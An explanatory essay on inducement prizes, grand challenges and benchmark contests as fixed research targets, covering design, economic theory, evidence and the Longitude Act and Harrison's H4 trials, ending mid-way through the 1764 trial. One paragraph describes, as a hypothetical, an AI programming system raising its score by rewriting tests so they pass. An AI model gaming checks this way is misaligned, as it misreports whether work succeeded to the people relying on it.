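# Inducement prizes and grand challenges as fixed targets for research

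## What is an inducement prize, and what does it fix in advance?

An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance for a specified result that nobody has achieved. Anyone who satisfies the entry rules may try for it, usually at their own expense, and the funder pays only if somebody succeeds. In the best-known example, the Longitude Act of 1714, the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude at sea. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* lists others. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs, more than four years of a captain's pay, for a better way to preserve food for its armies, and in 1809 it paid Nicolas Appert, whose method of heating food in sealed jars is the basis of modern canning. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and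 Charles Lindbergh collected it in 1927.

Governments and foundations have returned to inducement prizes in recent decades. Challenge Works' *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), a literature review for the British government, cites a count by the consultancy McKinsey of 219 prizes worth more than $100,000 each, whose total value grew more than fifteenfold between 1970 and 2009. In the United States, a 2010 law allowed every federal agency to run prize competitions, and the prize money offered under it rose from $247,000 in fiscal 2011 to over $37 million in fiscal 2018.

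The terminology for inducement prizes is not settled. Roberts, Brown and Stott (2019), in *Using Innovation Inducement Prizes for Development*, found that writers use "challenge prize", "innovation contest" and "innovation challenge" to mean much the same thing, and also apply some of these names to schemes that hand out money before any work begins. They listed 162 prizes that seemed relevant to development in poorer countries and discarded 151, some because the "prize" was actually a competition for grants.

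### Other ways of paying for research

The usual contrast is with a recognition prize such as the Nobel, which honours work that somebody has already done. A chemist may hope to win a Nobel, but it sets no technical goal for her to meet.

A grant funder chooses a researcher or institution on the basis of a proposal and pays as the work goes on, whether or not it succeeds. With a prize, the contestants bear the risk of failure. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) describes several consequences of this difference, offered as hypotheses because experience with prizes was limited. Contestants do not have to prove beforehand that they can succeed or account for what they spend, so a prize can attract informal teams and small firms that would never apply for a grant. However, they must find their own money first, which keeps other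 people out. Contestants also have reason to keep their findings to themselves until the competition ends, whereas a funder can make sharing a condition of a grant.

A contract comes closer to a prize, because the buyer says in advance what it wants. But the buyer also chooses the supplier and usually gives detailed instructions about the work, according to *Prize competitions*, a guide from GSA, the agency that helps the rest of the US government run them. *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) summarises a National Academies workshop where Jason Crusan, who had used prizes at NASA, said that a fixed-price contract works best when the agency can name the deliverables and dates, while a prize works best when the agency can state the problem and private customers might also want the solution.

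Patents leave the choice of problem to the inventor. The law grants an exclusive right for a limited time, and the value of that right depends on the market. Exclusive rights raise prices, so some people who would have bought at a competitive price go without, which economists call deadweight loss. Even with a patent, inventors capture only a small fraction of the benefit to society. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) starts from this point in its case for more prizes. Challenge Works points out that prize winners typically keep their intellectual property, although much of the theory treats prizes as a replacement for patents.

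### The parts of a target

The aim of an inducement prize is what the funder wants to bring about in the world, and the target is the result, specified in writing, that earns the reward, along with its measure, test and judge. The National Research Council committee made the same distinction, calling reduced pollution a "goal" and a harmless substitute for one polluting chemical an "objective". It thought that finding an objective to stand in for real success was "the most challenging intellectual aspect of contest design".

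American law requires an agency to publish five things about a prize competition, according to the statute on FindLaw: the subject, who may enter, how to register, the size of the prize, and the basis for selecting a winner. Nearly all the difficulty is in setting the last of these, and the law gives little help with it.

An invented case makes the parts visible. Suppose a foundation wants fewer small children to fall ill from drinking river water. It offers $2 million to the first team whose household filter removes 99.99 per cent of the bacterium *E. coli* from 20 litres of water a day for thirty days, using parts that cost less than $10. A university laboratory will run the test, and the offer lapses after five years. (The case is not far-fetched. In 2007 the US National Academy of Engineering was due to give $1 million for the best way of removing arsenic from well water in countries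 such as Bangladesh.)

The **aim** is to reduce illness, and a funder can get even that wrong. If the children in these villages catch most of their infections from hands and food, a perfect filter in every house won't prevent most of the illness, however carefully the funder writes the remaining rules.

The **proxy measure** is a quantity the judge can score in place of the aim itself. Nobody can count the illnesses a filter prevents before the filter exists, so the foundation counts bacteria and adds up the price of the parts. *E. coli* is a sensible choice because it indicates faecal contamination, but viruses are far smaller than bacteria and may pass through pores that stop *E. coli*. Neither number reflects taste, or whether a tired parent will keep using a filter that takes an hour to fill a jug.

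The prize also fixes the **required level** of performance. Engineers often express removal as a logarithm, log₁₀(bacteria in ÷ bacteria out), so removing 99.99 per cent is a "log reduction" of 4. A filter that does this reduces a million *E. coli* in every 100 millilitres of river water to 100, and a thousand to 0.1 on average. Both results get the same score, but the second leaves much safer water. The level can also be so low that a filter already on sale wins, or so high that nobody enters. The committee advised asking for a significant but achievable advance on what people can already do, which is sound but assumes that the funder knows what people can already do.

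The **test procedure** determines what the target number means. If the laboratory tests water filters with clean tap water and added bacteria, the filters are not exposed to silt, and one that works for thirty days in the laboratory may clog in the first week of the rains. Teams that know what is in the test water can also design their filters specifically for it.

A prize also needs a **judge**. US agencies may not appoint anyone with a personal or financial interest in a contestant. The National Research Council committee also argued that well-written rules and objective criteria should prevent an agency from favouring its own grantees. That seems optimistic, because even in the filter test a technician draws the samples, and someone must decide whether a cracked casing on day 29 is a failure of the filter or a laboratory accident. The committee accepted that when possible solutions vary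 widely, a panel of experts may have to judge them, with more room for dispute.

A short deadline on a water filter prize favours small changes to existing filters, but without a deadline the prize may still be on offer after piped water has made it pointless. The committee preferred contests to have an end date, with the largest running for five to ten years. It also wanted the funder to be free to end a contest early if someone who had not registered solved the problem first.

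The last element is the **payment rule**. The foundation in the example pays the whole sum for a laboratory result, so the winners have no obligation to make any more filters for the villages. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes like XPRIZE, large public competitions run by an American foundation, have typically rewarded demonstrations rather than products that people can use at scale. They suggest making the reward depend on a market test. Prizes can also carry other conditions. Napoleon's government, for example, made Appert publish his method. The committee advised against forcing winners to give their inventions away, because that might deter entrants, but it wanted any winner who neither used nor licensed an invention to be required to negotiate in good faith with a firm that would use it. The amount matters too, because an oversized prize can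 attract wasteful duplication.

### Four forms

The filter prize is a threshold prize, which the National Research Council calls "first-past-the-post" because the money goes to the first team to reach a fixed level. A team gains nothing by exceeding that level, so the rule suits a satisficer, a decision maker that accepts any option that is good enough. The same foundation could instead hold a ranked contest and pay for the best filter submitted by a certain date. It would be sure to have a winner, but the winning filter might not be good unless the foundation also set a minimum, an option the committee suggested. The funder can describe what it wants more vaguely in a ranked contest, because the judges only need to compare the entries.

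An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a future product that meets a specification. The specification, called the target product profile, lists the minimum properties a product must have to qualify. For the filter, the foundation might add $5 to the price of each of the first million qualifying units. A filter that passed the laboratory test but that no family or health ministry bought would earn nothing. A benchmark challenge is a recurring or standing test on which organisers score and compare methods, with or without prize money. For example, a laboratory might test all known filters on a new set of river samples every two years and publish a table of the results.

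| Form | Who decides | When the work ends | What the funder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold prize | A judge who checks entries against a fixed level | When a team reaches the level, or at the deadline if none does | A fixed sum, usually to the first team; nothing if all fall short |
| Ranked contest | Judges, or a score, that put the entries in order | At the deadline | A fixed sum to the best entry, whatever its level, unless the rules set a minimum |
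| Advance market commitment | Experts who check the product against the profile, then buyers who choose whether to order it | When the subsidy runs out or the commitment expires | A subsidy on each unit sold |
| Benchmark challenge | Organisers who score answers by a common method | At the close of each round; a standing test has no end | Often nothing beyond a published ranking |

The bottom row is included because its main example here, CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), fixes in advance almost everything that a prize does, although it pays no prize money. In CASP, research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The organisers set the measure, the assessors, the closing date, and a blind test, in which competitors submit without knowing the answers. The National Research Council committee remarked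 that, for academics, prizes tend to replace professional reputation with money and public acclaim. In CASP the reward is still professional reputation, which is strong enough to steer a great deal of work. CASP also provides evidence that a single prize cannot, because its organisers repeat the exercise every two years and the record shows what happens to a measure after a whole field has spent decades trying to score well on it.

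### How the measure and the aim come apart

The general worry about all four forms is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. In its popular version, a measure made into a target tends to stop being a good measure. This can happen without any trickery, as with the filter. Before the prize, the share of *E. coli* that a filter removed might have been a fair guide to its quality, because a maker who was careful about bacteria was probably careful about the seals and the casing too. Once $2 million depends on removing bacteria, a sensible team moves its effort from the seals to the pores. Scores rise, but a buyer can infer less from a high score about the rest of the filter.

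Specification gaming is meeting the letter of a target in a way its author did not intend. The foundation's rules require a filter to work for thirty days, but the foundation wants one that works for years. A team could load its cartridge with just enough disinfectant to last thirty days, and the filter would pass every test but be useless on day 31. This differs from fraud, such as giving the laboratory a doctored sample, because the team has broken no rule.

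Reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI system that exploits its scoring or training signal. Suppose a programming system must repair a piece of software, and its score is the share of automated tests that the software passes. The system can raise its score by repairing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that they pass whatever the software does. If the score is also the reward in training, training will strengthen the shortcut as well as the repair, and the system may take similar shortcuts in later tasks.

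This leaves open how often the gap between target and aim matters. A crude target sometimes does very well, and a funder who waited for a perfect one would never offer a prize. The question is therefore when hitting the target achieves the aim. Prizes are a good place to look for an answer because their rules are written down and, for the older ones at least, the results are known. The question now also applies to research agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps with little human help. Users commonly give them a measure and a test, as a prize does its contestants, and let them choose the method. The other half of the inquiry is what the record of prizes implies for the quality of these agents' work and for the limits on what they will do to reach a target.

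## When do economic theory and data say a fixed target works?

Economists who write about prizes usually start with what the funder knows and what researchers know. A funder who can already tell which laboratory will succeed may as well hire it, but one who can describe the result without being able to pick the researcher has reason to announce the result it wants and let researchers decide whether to try. Economists call grants and contracts "push" funding, and prizes and purchase commitments "pull" funding. Pull funding does not ensure that the funder has chosen the right result, and the theory is harder on that question.

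### What a funder has to know

Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) is the standard comparison of patents, prizes and contracts. According to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a July 2026 guide to the literature by Challenge Works, Wright found that any of the three could be best, depending on how much the funder knows about the result's value and cost compared with the researchers. Contracts suit routine work that will probably succeed. Prizes suit difficult work that has a fair chance of success, especially when capable researchers are scarce or the funder doesn't know who they are.

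Suppose a result would be worth £10 million to the public, and only the firms know what it would cost to achieve. If the funder offers £10 million, firms that can do it for less will go ahead and the rest will stay out. Both decisions are right, and the funder doesn't need to know any firm's costs.

A prize can also attract too many competitors. If three firms could each succeed for £3 million, each has a one-in-three chance of winning a £10 million prize. That chance is worth £3.3 million on average, so all three enter and together spend £9 million on a result that one of them could have produced for £3 million. A £5 million prize would have attracted only one firm, since two would expect £2.5 million each, but the funder cannot choose that amount without knowing the firms' costs. Wright preferred prizes to patents only where the funder is well informed about both value and cost. Otherwise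 a patent does better, because the inventor's profit then depends on what buyers will pay.

Michael Kremer proposed in 1998 to use the market to find out what an invention is worth. The inventor first takes out a patent. The government then auctions it, usually without intending to sell, and uses the bids to estimate its value to a private owner. The government offers the inventor that sum plus a markup, because the public normally gains more than an owner could earn, and puts the invention in the public domain. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent, which gives everyone a reason to bid honestly. Kremer's scheme needs no fixed target. The advance market commitment keeps a target but borrows part of his idea by letting buyers decide whether the product is worth having.

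Policy writers have reduced the information argument to a rule: use a prize when the goal is clear and the path to it is not. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) repeated the rule in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, but put low confidence in it. They could not find the source of the consultancy McKinsey's version, for example. Maurer and Scotchmer were more cautious still and argued that these ways of paying for research can only be compared within a specific creative environment. A clear goal may also not be enough, since the water filter prize had one and could still have missed its aim.

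The usual alternative to a prize is to reward a good idea with the contract to carry it out. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2021) models a public buyer who wants an innovator to come up with a project and then wants a firm, perhaps a different one, to build it. The buyer cannot see how hard the innovator works but can verify how valuable the project is. The paper supports this assumption with examples such as the speed of a medical test or the fuel efficiency of a bus. If the buyer can also see what building would cost each firm, the familiar advice holds, and the buyer should pay a cash prize whenever the project's value clears a threshold and give the building work to the firm with the lowest cost.

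The advice changes if only the firms know their own costs. The building contract then includes some profit that the buyer cannot eliminate, and the buyer can use it to encourage good projects by favouring the innovator in the tender when its project is good and handicapping it when the project is poor. Even a slight bias increases the reward for a good idea, and it costs the buyer very little because it changes the winner only when two firms' costs are nearly equal. In this version of the model, the buyer adds cash only for the most valuable projects. Che and colleagues point out that Chile and South Korea already give extra points in a tender to firms that proposed the project.

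The result matters for any funder who wants a product used, not just demonstrated. A foundation that wants filters in villages will have to pay someone to make them, and by this argument it should use that order to reward the innovator before it adds to the prize. The model also covers a buyer who cannot verify a project's value well enough to base a contract on it. That buyer cannot pay more for better work, so its best policy is to favour the innovator to the same degree whatever the idea's quality.

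### Effort that the judge cannot score

Most funders can verify only part of what they want. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed why paying workers heavily for the tasks an employer can measure draws their effort away from the rest, as the filter prize shifted its team's effort from the seals to the pores. Economists now usually call this the multitask problem.

Suppose a team has 10 units of effort to divide between an instrument's accuracy, *a*, and its usability, *p*. The instrument is worth *a* × *p*, because it is useless if its readings are wrong or if nobody can operate it. The best split is 5 units on each, which makes the instrument worth 25.

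If the funder holds a ranked contest and scores only accuracy, a team that puts 9 units into accuracy loses to a team that puts in 10. Every team that wants to win therefore puts in all 10 and leaves nothing for usability, so the winning instrument is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

A threshold prize for an accuracy of 6 does far better with the same crude measure. Accuracy beyond 6 earns nothing extra, so a team has up to 4 units left for usability, and the instrument could be worth up to 6 × 4 = 24. The funder also doesn't need to set the threshold exactly at the ideal level of 5. A threshold of *T* leaves 10 − *T* units for usability, so the instrument could be worth up to *T*(10 − *T*) = 25 − (*T* − 5)². Missing the ideal by one unit lowers this maximum by 1, and missing it by three lowers it by 9.

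However, the threshold leaves room for usability without rewarding it. A team that cares only about the money can stop at an accuracy of 6. A race to be first is worse, because it penalises teams that also work on usability. If each team can do one unit of work a week, a team that works only on accuracy claims the prize in week 6. A team that splits its work 6 to 4 between accuracy and usability reaches an accuracy of 6 in week 10, after the prize has gone. The winning instrument has no usability and is worth 0, as in the ranked contest.

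The winner could still spend the next four weeks making the instrument usable, but only if something other than the prize makes that worthwhile. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018), whose theory Challenge Works summarises, think that a patent can do this. The cash rewards the features that the funder can measure, and the patent rewards the others, because buyers notice whether a product is pleasant to use and easy to repair. This would be a good reason for large modern prizes to let winners keep their intellectual property. Murray and colleagues, who followed the automotive XPRIZE, found that the prize's designers were trying to balance a measurable fuel economy of 100 miles per gallon equivalent against consumer appeal, which they could not measure.

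The patent remedy depends on customers with money. A firm with a patent on a household filter for poor villages would earn little from making it more convenient, so firms are likely to neglect the unmeasured features where markets already fail and funders most often propose prizes.

The exception is when tasks are complementary. *Push or pull?*, an economics article on performance pay, notes that a stronger incentive on one such task leads to more effort on the others. One change to the example above shows something similar. If each unit of work on accuracy also produces half a unit of usability, perhaps because a steadier mechanism is easier to read, the ranked contest on accuracy gives *a* = 10 and *p* = 5, worth 50, which is the best anyone can do with 10 units. The threshold of 6 gives *a* = 6 and *p* = 3 + 4 = 7, worth 42. The ranked contest goes from worst to best although the rules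 and the measure are the same. A funder who wants to know whether a narrow score is safe therefore has to find out whether the unscored qualities improve along with the scored one, and can't learn this from the rules alone.

### A fixed date or a fixed level

In 1995, the economist Curtis Taylor distinguished between a research tournament, which fixes the date, and an innovation race, which fixes the quality (quoted in Halac, Kartik and Liu, *Contests for Experimentation*, 2016). The tournament corresponds to the ranked contest, and the race to the threshold prize.

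A race needs an exact target because the funder commits to paying whoever reaches it. If the rules require an accuracy of 6 but sailors or doctors need 8, the funder will have spent the money before anyone notices. Contestants also need an exact target to know when to stop working and claim the prize.

When a contest ends on a fixed date, judges who compare the entries can see that one instrument is awkward to hold, even if no rule covers it. If teams expect the judges to care about usability as much as accuracy, the ranked contest in the example produces the 5 and 5 split after all. Teams may well not expect this, because each has to guess what the judges will like.

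Ranking entries also helps when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983) showed that tournaments can adjust for shocks that affect every contestant. If a drought halves every farmer's crop, the best farmer still wins a ranked contest, but nobody might reach a fixed yield. A funder who sets a fixed target for new research takes a similar risk, because the problem may prove harder or easier for everyone than the funder expected.

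Ranked contests have weaknesses too, and one is that all the entrants may try the same approach. *Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) represents the possible approaches to a problem as points on a line. One point is the ideal approach, but nobody knows which, and a firm's result gets worse the further its approach is from that point. If all points are equally likely to be ideal, two firms that both choose the middle miss the ideal by a quarter of the line's length on average. If they instead choose the points a quarter of the way from each end, the better of the two misses by only an eighth on average, so the buyer would like them to spread out.

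With a single fixed prize, two competing firms do not try different approaches. If the possible approaches lie on a line and the best one is unknown, a firm that moves towards its rival's position becomes the closer one to a larger share of the line, so both end up in the middle. To encourage variety, Letina and Schmutzler propose a "bonus tournament" in which the buyer names a high and a low price. After everyone sees the results, each firm asks for one of the two prices, and the buyer will pay the high one only to a firm whose lead in quality is worth the difference. A firm can't gain such a lead by copying its rival. This result assumes two identical firms. Later theoretical work finds that a plain fixed prize can produce plenty of variety when the contestants have different specialisms and neither has a clear advantage, which may be closer to most real contests.

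Halac and colleagues study contests whose target may be impossible. Contestants learn from their own and others' failures and may give up too soon. Halac and colleagues show that a funder can sometimes do better by keeping results secret until the end and splitting the prize equally among all who succeed than by following the usual advice, which is to announce any success at once and give the whole prize to whoever succeeds first.

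Their simplest case has two teams and two rounds. Suppose the prize is £1 million and each attempt costs £90,000. There is an even chance that the result is possible, and if it is, each attempt succeeds half the time. Both teams try in round one and fail. If the organiser announces this, the chance that the result is possible falls from one in two to one in five, so a second attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. The average reward for success is £750,000, because both teams might succeed in round two and split the prize. A second attempt is worth £75,000 on average, less than it costs, so both teams stop.

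If the organiser keeps results secret, a team that has failed once knows only about its own failure. It puts the chance that the result is possible at one in three, which gives a second attempt a one-in-six chance of success. Sharing the prize lowers the average reward for success to £625,000, because the other team may have succeeded already, but the attempt is still worth about £104,000, so the team carries on. It would not carry on if only one of the two rules changed. The second attempt would be worth £62,500 under secrecy with a single winner, because the other team may already have won the money, and £75,000 under sharing with open announcements.

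According to a Columbia Business School summary of the research, Marina Halac advises that a contest can open with one winner and public results, then switch to secrecy and a shared prize at a set point, which should come earlier the less likely success is. The scheme works only if the organiser can recognise a success with certainty, so the target has to be exact. Under sharing, a team that reaches the target in week 10 gets the same share as one that reached it in week 6. This removes the race, so teams are no longer penalised for spending time on usability, although Halac and colleagues did not design the scheme for that purpose.

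### What the data measure

There is plenty of theory of this kind but little data. In *Innovation Inducement Prizes*, Williams (2012) reviewed the research for US agencies and called for careful empirical evaluations. Ten years later, Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself. They quote Michael Burstein and Fiona Murray, who called modern innovation prizes "a scholarly mystery". In 2026 Challenge Works, which runs prizes and so has no motive to play down the evidence for them, still reported a lack of robust studies. The main difficulty is working out what researchers would have invented without the prize.

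Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the annual competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, matching 15,032 competing inventions to British patent records. When the Society doubled the number of awards, about 33 per cent more inventors entered. In one version of the analysis, each additional medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents. Medals had a stronger effect than money, apparently because manufacturers could advertise them to buyers.

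The Society may have offered prizes in fields that were already busy, so Brunt and colleagues looked separately at categories that came up by strict rotation, and still found the effect. They also found no sign that inventors were simply switching from other work. The study is careful, but it measures entries and patents, so it doesn't establish that English farms produced more food or needed less labour. Kudymowa and colleagues trust the direction of the effect but doubt that much can be inferred from it about prizes for other technologies today.

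Moser and Nicholas (2013) studied the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 and found that technologies that won medals had 40 per cent more patenting afterwards than entries that did not win. They attribute the increase to publicity. They too measured patents, and the medals went to inventions that already existed, so the result is better evidence about the attention a prize attracts than about the effect of setting a target.

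The strongest evidence on prizes comes from recognition prizes, which have no fixed target. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) compared scientific topics linked to 405 recognition prizes with similar topics that had none, and found that the prizewinning topics had 40 per cent more publications and 33 per cent more citations in the years after the award. Kudymowa and colleagues gave this study more weight than any evidence they found on inducement prizes. It slightly weakens the case for fixed targets, because some of what a prize achieves may come from drawing attention to a subject, whatever the rules require.

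Sigurdson (2021) studied a contest that did have a target, the 2005 Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He compared participants with similar researchers who had not taken part, more than 1,600 people in all, and found that participants had 31 per cent more co-authors a year over the next ten years. This shows a change in how people worked, but not that the contest led to better vehicles.

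Advocates of prizes often cite how much money they draw in. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that entrants in large inducement prizes typically spend between two and ten times the prize money, but they warn that they had not checked the underlying figures and that unsuccessful prizes may not have been studied. The three firms that spent £9 million to do a £3 million job would score well on this measure, but spending is a cost of reaching the aim and doesn't show that anyone has reached it.

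The economic historian Zorina Khan has questioned whether prizes rewarded the right things. Her 2015 history of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century awards describes arbitrary decisions, bias and a lack of transparency, and she calls the record a "cautionary tale". At the National Academies workshop she argued that when a panel decides what an invention is worth, nothing corrects its mistakes, whereas a bad product does badly in a market. Her objection is serious for prizes with vague criteria and powerful judges, but less so for a prize with a published test that anybody can repeat. It also applies less well where there is no market to correct mistakes, and Khan accepts that prizes can be useful there.

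More recent experience partly supports her, even where the criteria were objective. Barbara Kowatsch, who had worked on the European Commission's prizes, told the same workshop that the Commission had run 24 of them since 2012 and chose subjects partly by whether it could verify the results against objective standards. The early prizes, with goals set largely from the top, led to less commercial use than the Commission had hoped. It later took a more bottom-up approach, with fewer, larger prizes.

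Online contests offer much better data, because organisers run thousands of them and record every score. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 software contests to find out whether more competitors help. Average performance fell as contests grew, since each entrant had less chance of winning and so less reason to try hard. But having more entrants also made an exceptionally good entry more likely. On problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, this second effect was stronger and the winning entry improved, while on simpler problems more entrants made the outcome worse. The results fit the idea that prizes suit problems where nobody knows which approach will work. The study measured only scores, though, so a client might still have found the best-scoring program awkward to use or maintain.

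Lemus and Marshall (2021) used data from the prediction-contest website Kaggle and an experiment with students to study public leaderboards, which show competitors how they stand while a contest is still open. Some competitors gave up when they saw how far behind they were, but on average the leaderboard improved the results. This finding, too, is about how well people score on a given target.

In one of the few randomised trials, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) assigned 184 people in a software innovation contest to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or the same sum split among the ten best proposals. The contest asked for ways to help small Mexican healthcare providers share medical equipment. About a third of each group submitted something, and the judges' overall quality scores were similar. Proposals in the single-prize group were more novel, almost entirely because of teams, whose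 projects were about 25 per cent more novel than those of teams in the other group. The judges scored five criteria, so the outcome is broader than one number, but they assessed proposals rather than whether clinics actually shared equipment.

A 2013 study by Lakhani and colleagues comes closest to measuring a contest's actual aim. They restated an immunology problem as the general task of writing an algorithm to analyse immune-system data, and gave it to programmers with no special knowledge of immunology. The contestants produced 89 new computational approaches, some of which outperformed the methods in use at Harvard Medical School and the US National Institutes of Health. The biologists wanted a better algorithm and the contest scored algorithms, so an entry was unlikely to score well without meeting their aim.

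## Did the Longitude Act specify what sailors needed?

Parliament had a harder job in 1714 than those biologists, because it wanted fewer wrecks and faster voyages but could test only how closely a method found a ship's position. Economists often cite the Longitude Act in favour of prizes, although John Harrison, the clockmaker who met its strictest limit, spent more than a decade fighting the judges for his money.

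### What Parliament asked for

A navigator in 1714 could work out latitude from the height of the sun or a star. Longitude was much harder because he had to know the time in two places. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a captain whose local noon falls at 3 p.m. Greenwich time is 45 degrees west of Greenwich. He could tell local time from the sun but had nothing on board to tell him Greenwich time. Sailors relied on dead reckoning, estimating their position from speed, heading and hours at sea, and the errors added up. In 1707 four naval ships ran aground on the Scilly Isles on their way home, and MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* puts the dead at over 2,000.

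The Act grew out of lobbying by William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, according to *The Board of Longitude* (2025). They wanted to anchor ships along the main sea routes to fire shells at regular intervals, so that a passing captain could calculate his distance from the time between flash and bang. A parliamentary committee asked Isaac Newton for his opinion. *The Marine Chronometer* (Gould, 1923) prints part of his evidence, in which he said that a watch could solve the problem in theory, but that nobody had yet made one that kept exact time despite a ship's motion and changes in heat, damp and gravity. He thought the Whiston and Ditton scheme would help a captain keep track of his longitude but not recover it once he had lost it. Parliament then sensibly offered a reward for any method that worked.

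The Act's preamble, transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, lists Parliament's aims as safer and quicker voyages, the preservation of ships and lives, and benefits to British trade and the honour of the kingdom. According to the museums' *Longitude Act 3*, the reward depended on how accurately a method found longitude. A method accurate to within one degree of a great circle, or 60 nautical miles, would earn £10,000. Accuracy to within two-thirds of that distance would earn £15,000, and to within half of it £20,000, more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman.

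According to Gould, inventors would receive the reward in two halves. They would get one half when most of the commissioners agreed that a method was "practicable and useful" and protected ships within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half when a ship using the method had sailed from Britain to a port in the West Indies without exceeding the permitted error. The commissioners could also pay less for a less accurate method and spend up to £2,000 on experiments. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, the Act provided for 24 commissioners, including senior naval officers, the Speaker of the House of Commons, the President of the Royal Society, the Astronomer Royal and professors of mathematics.

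This was a better target than the one in the water filter example because it had graded levels, left the choice of method open and required a real voyage. But Parliament did not say how many voyages a method had to work on, what it could cost, whether the inventor had to explain it, or whether anyone else had to be able to make it work. All of that depended on how the commissioners read "practicable and useful".

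### Three seconds a day

One degree of longitude is four minutes of time, so the half degree required for the top reward is two minutes. To stay within two minutes over a six-week voyage, a clock could drift by just under three seconds a day (120 seconds ÷ 42 days). According to Gould, the portable watches of about 1700 could not be trusted to within three minutes a day, so the top reward required roughly a sixtyfold improvement.

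The limit allowed a little more error in longitude away from the equator, because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. At the latitude of the English Channel, 30 nautical miles is about three-quarters of a degree, or three minutes of time. Few wrecks on the British coast would have counted as failures of timekeeping by that standard, since a ship can hit a rock while well within 30 miles of where its captain thinks it is.

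A navigator can use a clock that runs fast or slow, as long as it gains or loses the same amount each day. Clockmakers call this daily gain or loss the clock's "rate". If a clock gains three seconds a day, the navigator subtracts 126 seconds after six weeks. If it has really been gaining four, he is left with an error of 42 seconds, or about ten minutes of longitude (a minute of longitude is a sixtieth of a degree).

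The rival method, called lunar distances, used the moon as a clock. The moon moves against the stars by about half a degree, its own width, every hour. A navigator measures the angle between the moon and a chosen star, then looks up the Greenwich time for that angle in a table. The method needs very precise measurements and good tables of the moon's position. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in the angle puts the time out by two minutes and the longitude by half a degree, the largest error allowed for the £20,000 reward. Newton thought the tables of his day would put a ship's longitude out by two or three degrees.

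Both methods matured at about the same time. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer published much better lunar tables in 1752. The English astronomer Nevil Maskelyne tested them on a voyage to St Helena in 1761 and published a guide for sailors in 1763. In 1767 he started the *Nautical Almanac*, an annual set of tables that spared navigators much of the calculation.

### The voyage to Jamaica

Harrison was a carpenter from the north of England who had taught himself to make clocks. He went to London to see Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, who sent him on to George Graham, one of the best clockmakers in the city. In 1736 he took his first sea clock to Lisbon. On the way back he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. The commissioners held their first recorded meeting in 1737, 23 years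 after the Act, to discuss this clock, and agreed to give him £500 towards a better one. He spent most of the next 20 years on two more clocks, and in 1759 he finished a large watch, about five inches across, that historians call H4.

John Harrison's son William took the watch H4 to Jamaica on HMS *Deptford* in November 1761. Nine days after losing sight of land, the ship's longitude was 13° 50′ west by dead reckoning and 15° 19′ by the watch. The captain offered William odds of five to one that the watch was wrong but held his course, and they sighted the Madeira islands the next morning. When they reached Jamaica in January 1762, H4 was five seconds slow after allowing for its rate. That is an error of 1¼ minutes of longitude, or slightly more than one nautical mile at that latitude. The strictest limit in the Act was 30 nautical miles.

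In August the commissioners refused to certify that Harrison had met the terms of the Act. They objected, among other things, to how he had established the watch's rate at Portsmouth. The concern was reasonable, because a single check at the end of a voyage proves nothing unless somebody has fixed the rate beforehand. A watch that is four minutes fast after 60 days is perfect if its owner knows that it always gains four seconds a day. But the objection was too weak to support the refusal, because the rate would have had to be wrong by nearly two seconds a day to put H4 outside the limit on a nine-week voyage.

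The commissioners also doubted whether anyone knew Jamaica's true longitude well enough to check a watch against it. They had planned to establish it by observing eclipses of Jupiter's moons, which observers in different places can use as a common time signal. The ship sailed too late in the season for this, so they accepted the existing figure. If that figure was wrong by half a degree, the trial could not distinguish an excellent watch from one that had narrowly failed.

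Their most interesting argument was that someone might take a gross (144) of ordinary watches to the West Indies and claim the reward for whichever one happened to be right. If each watch may gain or lose up to three minutes a day, its error after six weeks lies between 126 minutes fast and 126 minutes slow. If every error in that range is equally likely, the chance of being within two minutes is 4 in 252, or 1.6 per cent, and the gross would contain about two winners on average. So the Act's voyage test could have rewarded luck, but it is hard to believe that it did in Harrison's case. He had announced before sailing that he would rely on H4 alone, and on the same assumptions the chance of one watch coming within five seconds is about one in 1,500.

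The Board (as people had begun to call the commissioners) ordered a second trial, according to the minutes in the Cambridge Digital Library. It said the watch had not yet proved as useful as the Act required, but gave Harrison £2,500 because the invention was still of "considerable Utility to the Public".

### The second trial

The next voyage, to Barbados in 1764, was a much better experiment. Before it began, William Harrison sent the Admiralty a declaration that H4 would gain three seconds a day at 42°F, keep exact time at 72°F and lose one second a day at 82°F. He would accept an average gain of one second a day for the voyage. Because he had declared the rate in advance, he could not adjust it once he knew the answer. Two astronomers went ahead to establish the island's longitude by observing the moons of Jupiter.

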